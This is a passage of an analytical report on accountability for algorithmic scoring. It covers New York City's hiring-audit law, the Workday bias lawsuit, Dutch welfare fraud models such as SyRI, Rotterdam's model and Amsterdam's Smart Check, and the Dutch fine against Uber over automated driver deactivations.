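where n is the known number of applicants in a group, s the number selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. They found that 70% of the published ratios they could test might really lie below 0.8. That is a worst case, since it assigns all the missing people to one group at a time. When they assumed instead that the missing people resembled the known ones in race and sex, the share fell to 28%.

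### What employers published

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find any of this information. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

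The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have sent its notices by email, or might have decided that its software doesn't carry enough weight in the decision to count. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count only the employers that comply. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Two companies using the same software can have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

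Only nine of the 386 published ratios in the Cornell sample were below 0.8, but employers had reason to withhold bad results. A rejected applicant could use a low ratio as evidence in court, and a discrimination suit can cost far more than the city's fines. Auditors told interviewers in a companion study that many, if not most, hiring tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with two low ratios before the students began their search. This is what one would expect to see if employers were hiding results on a large scale, but it doesn't prove that they were.

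Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours assembling a larger collection of 116 audits, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found that 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Cornell result, because the 53% counts audits rather than individual ratios. A full audit contains 23 ratios, so if about 2% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, roughly four in ten full audits would include at least one. For the same reason, a single low ratio among 23, perhaps for a group of a dozen people, is weak evidence against a tool.

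The quality of the audits is a bigger concern than the ratios they report. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. More than half reported a ratio above 1, which the city's definition rules out. Some auditors who used test data generated the applicants' scores at random, so their results did not measure bias in the software. Several employers that use the vendor HireVue, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted partly identical results, apparently because their audits drew on the same pooled data. Readers could not tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

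Some companies advertised their audit results as showing that their tools were unbiased. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

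### How the city enforced the law

The state's chief auditor, the New York State Comptroller, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department had waited for complaints, and the complaint system barely worked. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to take the matter up with the employer supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells Local Law 144 audits.)

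The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and public posting. One employer may account for several of these. The department had mostly ignored its own investigation workbook and had not consulted the city's technology office when judging potential violations.

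The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its limited resources justified waiting for complaints. The first claim is weak because most callers couldn't get through and applicants rarely know what software scored them. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly audit deadline, and consult the technology office. But it would not research why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

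Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff disagreed, saying the department had that power but rarely used it. If the staff are right, the city could enforce the law far more actively without amending it.

After that reply, in early 2026, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that a new Research and Analytics Division will help it pursue investigations that depend on data. The law firm names algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But much of the department's new activity concerns prices,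 fees and subscriptions, and more investigators will not by themselves settle which hiring tools the law covers. Meanwhile, New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

### Paperwork or poor drafting

Some critics think New York's experience shows that audit laws mostly produce documents. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, told the human-resources association SHRM that the law is "absolutely toothless". The students' search supports her view. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. Fewer than a third of the documents they flagged as possible audits were audits. *New Research*, from Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that job seekers can't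 be expected to find or use the disclosures.

Even an applicant who found and understood an audit could not tell whether a human reader would be less biased than the tool, because employers publish nothing about bias among their recruiters. A ratio of 0.74 for the tool is a poor reason to ask for a human reader if the recruiters' ratio would be 0.6.

The researchers who documented these failures blame the way New York wrote and enforced its law, and they mostly want to repair audit laws. The law was originally going to cover most hiring tools, according to SHRM, but the city narrowed its scope late in the drafting. Wright and colleagues would extend it to any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer claims about how it uses the result. They also suggest a minimum acceptable ratio and a common public repository. Gerchick and colleagues would go further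 and make employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, so that a missing audit would show up as a violation. Both teams think the existing rules have at least created a record to study. One employer also told the Cornell team that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs because of the law.

These repairs would address null compliance, the more damaging half of the problem, because no one can judge a law without knowing how many employers it covers. They would do less to improve the audits themselves. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the impact ratio and the reliability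 of the data among the law's weak points, even though they work for an audit firm and wrote software to carry out the required tests. Finding every covered employer would give the regulator many more audits, but they would still measure scoring rates at the median.

New York does not require auditors to check whether high scorers do the job well, and a broader law of the same type would also not test whether a tool predicts the right thing. The health-care algorithm went wrong because it predicted costs instead of illness. A hiring tool could likewise give every group the same scoring rate while predicting something of no use to the employer.

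### Suing over unequal results

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a developer whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Local Law 144 does not regulate developers. Mobley alleges that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (WSB-TV, 2026). *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the algorithm kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. A New York audit would have been little help to him on two of his three grounds, because the city does not require figures on age or disability.

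Disparate-impact law goes further than an audit. Plaintiffs need not prove intent to discriminate. If they show that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, the defendant has to justify it, for instance by showing that it is related to the job. Plaintiffs can also demand internal records, which might reveal the thresholds that employers use. Kistler's suit against Eightfold, by contrast, does not depend on unequal results.

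Private suits have become more important because the federal government has cut back its own enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based on disparate impact alone. Congress wrote this kind of liability into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue. The change doesn't cover deliberate exclusion. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC suit over software that automatically rejected older applicants, and the federal government could still challenge a rule like that.

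The EEOC's retreat has mixed effects in New York. Wright and colleagues list the risk of EEOC action as one of the pressures that were supposed to make employers choose fairer tools, but also as a reason an employer might hide a bad audit. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.7 now has less to fear from publishing it and less reason to improve it. Some of both pressures remains because employers can still face private lawsuits.

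Workday has so far failed to end Mobley's case. In 2024 the federal court in California accepted that a software company could be liable as the agent of the employers that use its product, and in 2025 it let his age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The disputed claims include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law, according to Sunil (2026), in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*. Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this "odd" for a company based in California, since it would seem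 to subject Workday to the laws of every other state and country instead. The June ruling, which came more than three years into the case, did not decide whether the software discriminates.

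## Welfare fraud scores in the Netherlands

Dutch authorities have used scores for more than twenty years to choose which people who need welfare to check for fraud. Unlike job applicants who distrust an employer's software, these people cannot apply elsewhere. Four of the systems caused public controversy and are no longer used. They picked out people for officials to investigate but did not cut off payments directly. An investigation could lead to home visits, delayed payments and demands for money back.

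### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013, its benefits office used a self-learning model to estimate the risk that an application contained errors, based on dozens of indicators such as the number of children. Staff then checked the highest-risk applications by hand. *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), a decision by the national data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that from March 2016 to October 2018 one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applicants who did not have it and also matched other indicators were more likely to be checked.

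The regulator called this discriminatory because the office had no objective justification for treating people differently by nationality. It also objected that the office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and used nationality in its searches for organised fraud. The finance ministry accepted the findings and said the office had added the indicator because of the results of earlier inspections. Those results are weak evidence, since inspections find problems only among the people officials choose to inspect.

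The manual check did little to correct the model. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the officials doing the check received no information about why an application had a high score. Reviewers need to understand a model's output to check it meaningfully.

Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, notes that the model was only one of the ways officials selected parents and that the extent of its role remains unclear.

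The regulator received a tip about nationality data in April 2017. The office dropped the indicator eighteen months later, and the regulator reported its findings in July 2020 and imposed a €2.75 million fine in November 2021. A ministry pays its fines with public money, so the fine's main effect was to put the findings on record. In April 2022 the regulator fined the ministry another €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that the tax authority had kept since 2013 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2022). The list held some 270,000 people, including some of the childcare parents. DutchNews (2025) reports that most people on the list will get an apology but no money.

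Compensation for the childcare parents is still unfinished. One of the organisations handling claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The newspaper NRC found that the ministry had paid €30,000 or more each to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about these payments while help for real victims fell behind.

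Some of the families also lost custody of their children. The government had promised to reassess all of these removals but is not doing so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti told parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026) that a court in The Hague had held the State liable for the harm suffered by the children of one affected parent, in a ruling published in November 2026.

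### SyRI and the secret model

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) searched for fraud by linking records from tax, benefits, immigration and municipal bodies. The law behind it, in force from 2014, allowed it to use 17 categories of data. The Hague District Court (2020) said it could hardly think of any personal data that the list left out.

The State told the court that SyRI gave points for each indicator of possible fraud, with more points for more improbable indicators. A total above a preset cut-off produced a potential hit. One official example was someone who claimed welfare as a single person but a health-care allowance as a married one. If analysts at the labour inspectorate thought a hit worth investigating, the ministry issued a risk report, which it could keep for two years, and nobody had to tell the person concerned. Officials used SyRI only in what they called problem districts.

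Several civil society groups and two individuals sued in March 2018, and the court ruled 22 months later. It tested the law against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows the state to intrude only where necessary and proportionate. The judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, and held that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. They did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

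The court struck down the law because nobody outside the government could check the system. The State described SyRI as a simple decision tree that did not learn from data. The judges said they could not verify this because the State had withheld the model and its indicators even from them. The State argued that disclosing the indicators would lead people to change their behaviour. Citron and Pasquale proposed addressing this concern by showing the system to a regulator in confidence, but the Dutch law required no independent review before a project began.

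Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The court saw a risk that SyRI would link fraud to poverty or a migrant background, and it could not assess whether the safeguards removed that risk. The analysts' check didn't settle the question, because how they made the final selection was also secret.

The court treated the secrecy around SyRI as a violation in itself, so withholding the evidence counted against the State. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. Claimants who had to prove discrimination would probably have lost, since the State held all the evidence. The court also dismissed the two individuals' claims as inadmissible and ruled for three of the organisations, so the result did not depend on finding a person whom SyRI had wrongly flagged.

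After the ruling, the SyRI legislation had no binding effect. Privacy First, one of the organisations that won the case, reports that the government did not appeal and that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. But the judgment covered only SyRI, and Rotterdam also had its own fraud model.

### Reconstructing Rotterdam's model

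The consulting firm Accenture helped build Rotterdam's model, which the city used from 2017 to 2021. It ranked about 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and officials investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the model through public records requests. The city released the source code, the list of variables and eventually the model. It refused to release the training data but sent charts summarising each variable, and the reporters found real records, without names, in the charts' source code.

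The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person. Each tree was trained to correct the errors of the ones before it, and the score was the sum of their outputs. The 315 inputs included age, gender and command of Dutch. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) counts 54 that came from caseworkers' subjective judgements. One field recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

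To isolate the effect of a characteristic, the reporters made two copies of the data on 12,707 people. For gender, they listed everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, then ran both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth. In similar tests, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to score that high as people with good Dutch, and migrant mothers were more than five times as likely as single Dutch men.

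Parents' share of the top tenth was 1.7 times their share of the data. In the copy where the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other things parents tend to have in common, such as a past relationship.

The reporters also changed one typical man's record step by step until it matched the record of "Sara", an invented single mother. Rank 30,000 is the riskiest, and anyone ranked above 27,000 may face an investigation.

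| Change to the record | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| None (man aged 30, born in Rotterdam) | – | 16,815 |
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

What finally puts Sara at risk of a fraud investigation is a shortage of money, which is also why people need welfare.

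The model was not accurate enough to justify such differences. Being young raised a person's score more than any other factor, but the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880. The city's evaluation found the model 50% better than picking people at random. Random checks found violations among about 21% of recipients, so only about 32 of every 100 people flagged would have broken a rule. Some of those 32 would have made honest mistakes on a form, because the training data did not separate mistakes from fraud.

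The reporters could not show that the model made more errors about one group than another, because the city withheld the results of past investigations. Part of the gap between people who speak Dutch well and those who speak it poorly might reflect a real difference in how often they make mistakes on forms.

Rotterdam stopped using its welfare fraud model in 2021, after a critical external review. By then the city had used the model for about four years and changed its variables four times to try to remove bias. The code included a bias test that nobody had run, although the city says it ran similar ones. Journalists published their investigation in March 2023, adding public evidence of how the scores worked. The Pulitzer Center's story on Amsterdam credits that investigation with forcing Rotterdam to suspend the model, but the city had already stopped using it.

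### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to avoid the mistakes of earlier systems. A caseworker reviews each new welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who find nothing wrong in more than half of them. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening, cut the number of investigations and save €2.4 million a year. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its designers chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 would go to the investigators.

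In autumn 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. In response to the council's comments, the city used fewer variables and dropped age. In March 2022, after three meetings, the council asked the city to end the project. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project, and the city continued it.

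It first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained figures on how the original model treated people with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
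| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last, where a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The measures conflict, as they did with COMPAS, because the groups differed in the share of people with nothing to investigate. That share was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others (the second row divided by the third). The city chose to equalise the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

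Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do before automating a task. They wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch applicants, whereas Smart Check had done the opposite.

The city then corrected the model's bias by nationality, using the reweighing method that Alcarva tried on loan applicants. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the reverse among applicants who had not. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants.

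The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse, or from April to July according to the city's public description. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now made more mistakes about Dutch applicants than about others. According to the Pulitzer Center's story, caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel, but Lighthouse reports that Smart Check fully replaced them during the pilot. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare Smart Check only with the caseworkers' earlier work.

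Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, ended the project in November 2023. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### How the bias changed direction

Smart Check had no data on nationality, so the correction could only change how much other characteristics, such as the number of addresses, added to a score. The correction was also fitted to past applicants. Suppose that among people with nothing to investigate, non-Western applicants had scored 0.05 higher than Western ones, and the correction removed exactly that gap. If that gap were only 0.02 the next year before correction, the same correction would leave non-Western applicants 0.03 lower. The model would then wrongly flag more Western applicants.

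This could explain the reversal by nationality, but the reversal by gender is harder to explain. The city had not corrected for gender, and the reweighted model still wrongly flagged more men when the city tested it on the earlier applications. The bias against women appeared only in the pilot, which suggests either a change in who applied or chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a gap of about 22%. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would still occur about 15 times in 100. If the model made many more mistakes than that, chance becomes a weaker explanation.

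A separate problem was that the cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of people wrongly flagged, but not necessarily the differences between groups.

### Should Amsterdam have built it?

One view is that accountability worked in Amsterdam. The city decided beforehand what Smart Check had to achieve, measured the results on real applicants and stopped within months when it failed. It gave journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on data that privacy law barred it from sharing. The project also exposed bias among the caseworkers, who have now taken the job back. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that returning to them also means choosing a biased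 process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why software should meet a higher standard than people. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on its caseworkers' biases. On this view, refusing to build scores leaves welfare applicants exposed to unmeasured human prejudice.

Opponents argue that some scores should not be built at all. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, says the city used every recommended tool for responsible AI on "fundamentally a bad idea". Fraud is rare, so even a good score mostly flags honest people. If 30 of every 1,000 applications are fraudulent, a tool that finds 24 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones sends 97 honest people to the investigators. These people are often already short of money, and they cannot apply to another government.

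De Zwart also argues that testing for bias has no natural end, because a model that treats migrants fairly overall may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. The smaller the group, the harder the bias is to detect. Being able to challenge a decision afterwards may not satisfy the people affected either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

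Some of these arguments also apply to caseworkers, since fraud is just as rare when a person does the screening. De Zwart also objects to judging people's future behaviour from past data, but Smart Check looked for errors in applications people had already submitted.

A bigger weakness in the claim that accountability worked is that nobody outside the city's administration could make the city stop. The Participation Council objected in 2022, but the city went ahead. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and no court or regulator intervened. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked another 12 months of testing, and Groot Wassink could have granted them. Groot Wassink later explained that he would have found it very hard to defend a pilot with enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Political pressure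 was effective because the city had chosen to measure the bias, and a less conscientious city could have skipped the test and kept the system.

Dropping Smart Check was right on either view, because it sent more people to investigators without finding appreciably better cases. It is harder to decide what to do with a score that works. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender. Smart Check shows that leaving out gender is not enough to prevent unequal errors. Random checks would give every applicant the same chance of being investigated, and their results would be better data than past suspicions, but they would find fewer violations than an accurate score. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which treated applicants equally but was very intrusive.

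### The algorithm register

De Zwart would rather the city used an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The national Algorithm Register, a website where public bodies describe their software, already lists a similar tool, which helps municipalities find residents with incomplete state pensions who may qualify for extra assistance. Since July 2025 Amsterdam has also used software to identify requests that qualify for tax relief, according to the register's entry *Discharge advice tool*. Mistakes by such tools can still cost people money, but they do not put anyone under suspicion.

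An entry in the register typically gives a system's purpose, whether it is in use and which impact assessments its owner carried out. Fuller entries also describe the data and the role of staff. Some entries leave important fields blank. For example, Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry for a face-comparison tool classes it as "impactful" and in use, but lists no impact assessment.

The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the project ended. It lists the data sources and human review steps, and marks the system "out of use". It still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, judges applications better than staff and leads to fewer needless investigations. These claims were made before the pilot, and its results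 contradicted them. The entry gives no pilot results, no error rates for any group and no reason for stopping, so an official in another city who was considering the same system would see the three claims but not the evidence against them.

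## Uber's automated driver deactivations and the €825 million fine

Uber's software penalized drivers itself by shutting them out of the app through which they find work, whereas the Dutch welfare scores only prompted investigations. The regulator that fined the Dutch finance ministry over the childcare model has fined Uber €824,990,000 for these deactivations, and Uber is appealing.

### How drivers lost their accounts

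Passengers rate their driver after a trip, and Uber's software also tracks drivers' behavior. The software acted on both kinds of data, according to the European Data Protection Board's official summary of the case, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the signs of fraud included unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips a driver seemed to have accepted without intending to complete.

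| Trigger | What the software did, according to the regulator | Uber's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Suspended the account temporarily | Suspensions were usually brief, and a person reviewed any permanent removal |
| Low ratings | Suspended the account temporarily | Current policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions |
| Persistently low ratings | Removed the driver permanently | Uber has never automated permanent removals |

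A fraud signal is a guess about a driver's intent. A driver may leave the shortest route because the road is closed, or cancel a trip because the passenger seems dangerous, and the location record can look much like that of a driver committing fraud. Passengers can also give a low rating because of the price or the driver's accent. Often the only way to find out what happened is to ask the driver.

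### From a French complaint to a Dutch fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights group, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so under EU rules the Dutch authority took over the investigation. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint also covered the information Uber gave drivers and its transfers of their data outside the EU. Those parts led to fines of €10 million in December 2023 and €290 million in July 2024.

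The decision on deactivations came last. The authority dated it 17 August 2026 and published it four days later. It covers incidents from 2018 to 2022 and finds that Uber violated the GDPR in two ways. Uber broke Article 22 by leaving deactivations to software alone, and it did not tell drivers enough about how it decided them. The authority says Uber has since stopped both violations.

On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that Uber had appealed and that no court had issued a final ruling. Under Dutch law an appeal suspends a fine of this kind, so Uber does not have to pay yet. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the earlier Dutch fines against the company are also unresolved.

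### Uber's defence

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says it takes drivers' rights seriously. Its main factual argument is that few people were affected, since it removed 126 drivers in Europe for low customer ratings in 2021. About 120,000 drivers worked for Uber in Europe at the time of the violations behind the first fine, according to *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, so the removals would amount to roughly one driver in 950. If only those 126 drivers were harmed, the fine would be about €6.5 million per driver.

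But the 126 cover one year out of five and leave out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published its own total. The GDPR requires regulators to consider how many people a violation affected when they set a fine, so a court could accept that Uber broke the law and still reduce the amount.

Uber and the regulator also disagree about what happened. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent removals. But *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (DutchNews.nl, 2026) reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" removes drivers permanently through automated systems alone, which implies that it once did, though the wording may be the news site's. Even if Uber wins this point, the temporary suspensions would still be at issue. Uber has publicly defended those on the grounds that they were short, not that a person had approved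 them.

It is legally unclear how short a suspension must be before its effects are too slight for Article 22. The regulator argues that a blocked driver earns nothing through Uber while the block lasts. This is convincing for a week-long suspension, but less clearly so for a twenty-minute one. Without figures on how long the suspensions lasted, outsiders can't tell how many were short and how many were long.

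### When human review is more than a formality

The regulator had a fairly easy case because it found no human involvement. Companies more often have an employee somewhere in the process, and courts must decide whether that employee plays a real part in the decision.

EU data protection authorities have issued joint guidelines on what counts as meaningful human review. In the passages that Zwenne (2022) quotes, software may in effect produce a recommendation, and the decision is not fully automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account. The review must not be merely symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

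Drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian competitor, tested this standard in Amsterdam, where both companies had offices responsible for their data. The campaigners behind the cases, James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, had just beaten Uber in the UK Supreme Court (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision to make deductions from drivers' pay, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. But the court accepted Uber's account that a specialist team investigated its fraud cases and that two employees had to agree before the company removed anyone.

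The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view in April 2023, finding that the human reviews were only a symbolic act, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports. A second reviewer does not improve the check if both reviewers consider only what the software has already counted. The drivers had received messages saying that Uber had found fraud and deactivated their accounts, and nobody from the company had spoken to them, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

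The court also ordered Uber to give the drivers the factors behind each decision and their general weight, in enough detail for the drivers to challenge the decision, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by ADCU, the British drivers' union that supported the case. Uber could not refuse by claiming trade secrets. In a companion case, drivers asked Ola for the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" it kept on each of them, as WageIndicator notes. A platform that keeps such scores can affect a driver's income well before it removes him, for instance by offering him worse trips.

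The timing of human review matters as well as its quality. Monique Verdier, the deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said of Uber's deactivations, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Uber points out that drivers can now dispute a suspension, but they can do so only after their income has stopped. Reviewing every fraud signal before suspending anyone would let some drivers who are cheating keep working longer. That seems tolerable for an inflated fare, since Uber can refund the passenger, but would be less so for a suspected assault.

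Outsiders will struggle to check whether a review is real. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* asks platforms to publish how much authority their reviewers have and what training they get. That would help, though a well-trained reviewer with two minutes per case may still approve every decision the software makes. The rate at which reviewers overrule the software is also hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean careless reviewers or accurate software. A better test would be to slip known false alarms into the reviewers' cases and count how many they catch.

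Article 22 also creates an awkward incentive, because a company that adds meaningful human review takes its decisions outside the article. Metikoš (2023) notes that scholars disagree about whether the right to an explanation still applies in that case. The SCHUFA ruling narrowed this gap for scores that someone else relies on heavily.

### Is the fine large enough to deter?

Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, which puts the legal maximum of 4% at €1.78 billion. The fine is 1.85% of turnover, or about a week's revenue. It is the second largest under the GDPR, after a €1.2 billion fine against Meta. The delay allowed a larger fine, because the authority based the amount on 2025 turnover and Uber was a much smaller company when the violations ended.

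A company that thinks only about money should compare the fine with the cost of obeying the law. If reviewing cases costs C, the fine is F and the chance of having to pay it is p, review is cheaper when

p > C ÷ F

If Uber had needed to review 500,000 suspensions at €40 each, both deliberately high guesses, the reviews would have cost €20 million. A 2.4% chance of an €825 million fine would have made that worthwhile. If the courts cut the fine by nine-tenths, the chance would have to be 24%. Sterling notes that European fines on big technology companies often shrink or disappear during years of appeals.

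So the fine is probably large enough, and the doubt is about p. This case began with drivers who were organised enough to complain together. Brahim Ben Ali led them, with help from PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people get their data from apps, according to the association's own press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026). They needed that help because Uber had made records such as connection times, routes and customer comments very hard to obtain and interpret, according to LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024). A lone driver would have known only that the app had stopped working. Workers at a smaller platform, without a campaigner or a human rights group behind them, might never file a complaint.

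The delay also makes the fine a weaker lesson. It came six years after the complaint and eight years after the first incidents, and the managers who chose the thresholds in 2018 may well have left. The fine can't have caused Uber to stop, because the conduct had already ended. The Dutch investigation into data transfers, which came from the same complaint, opened in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, and the Amsterdam lawsuits were under way at the time. Either may have done more than the fine to change Uber's practice.

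### What drivers recovered

| Year | Decision | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | District court orders Uber to reinstate drivers | €3,536.89 in costs | Drivers |
| 2023 | District court penalises Uber for withholding explanations | €584,000 | Two drivers |
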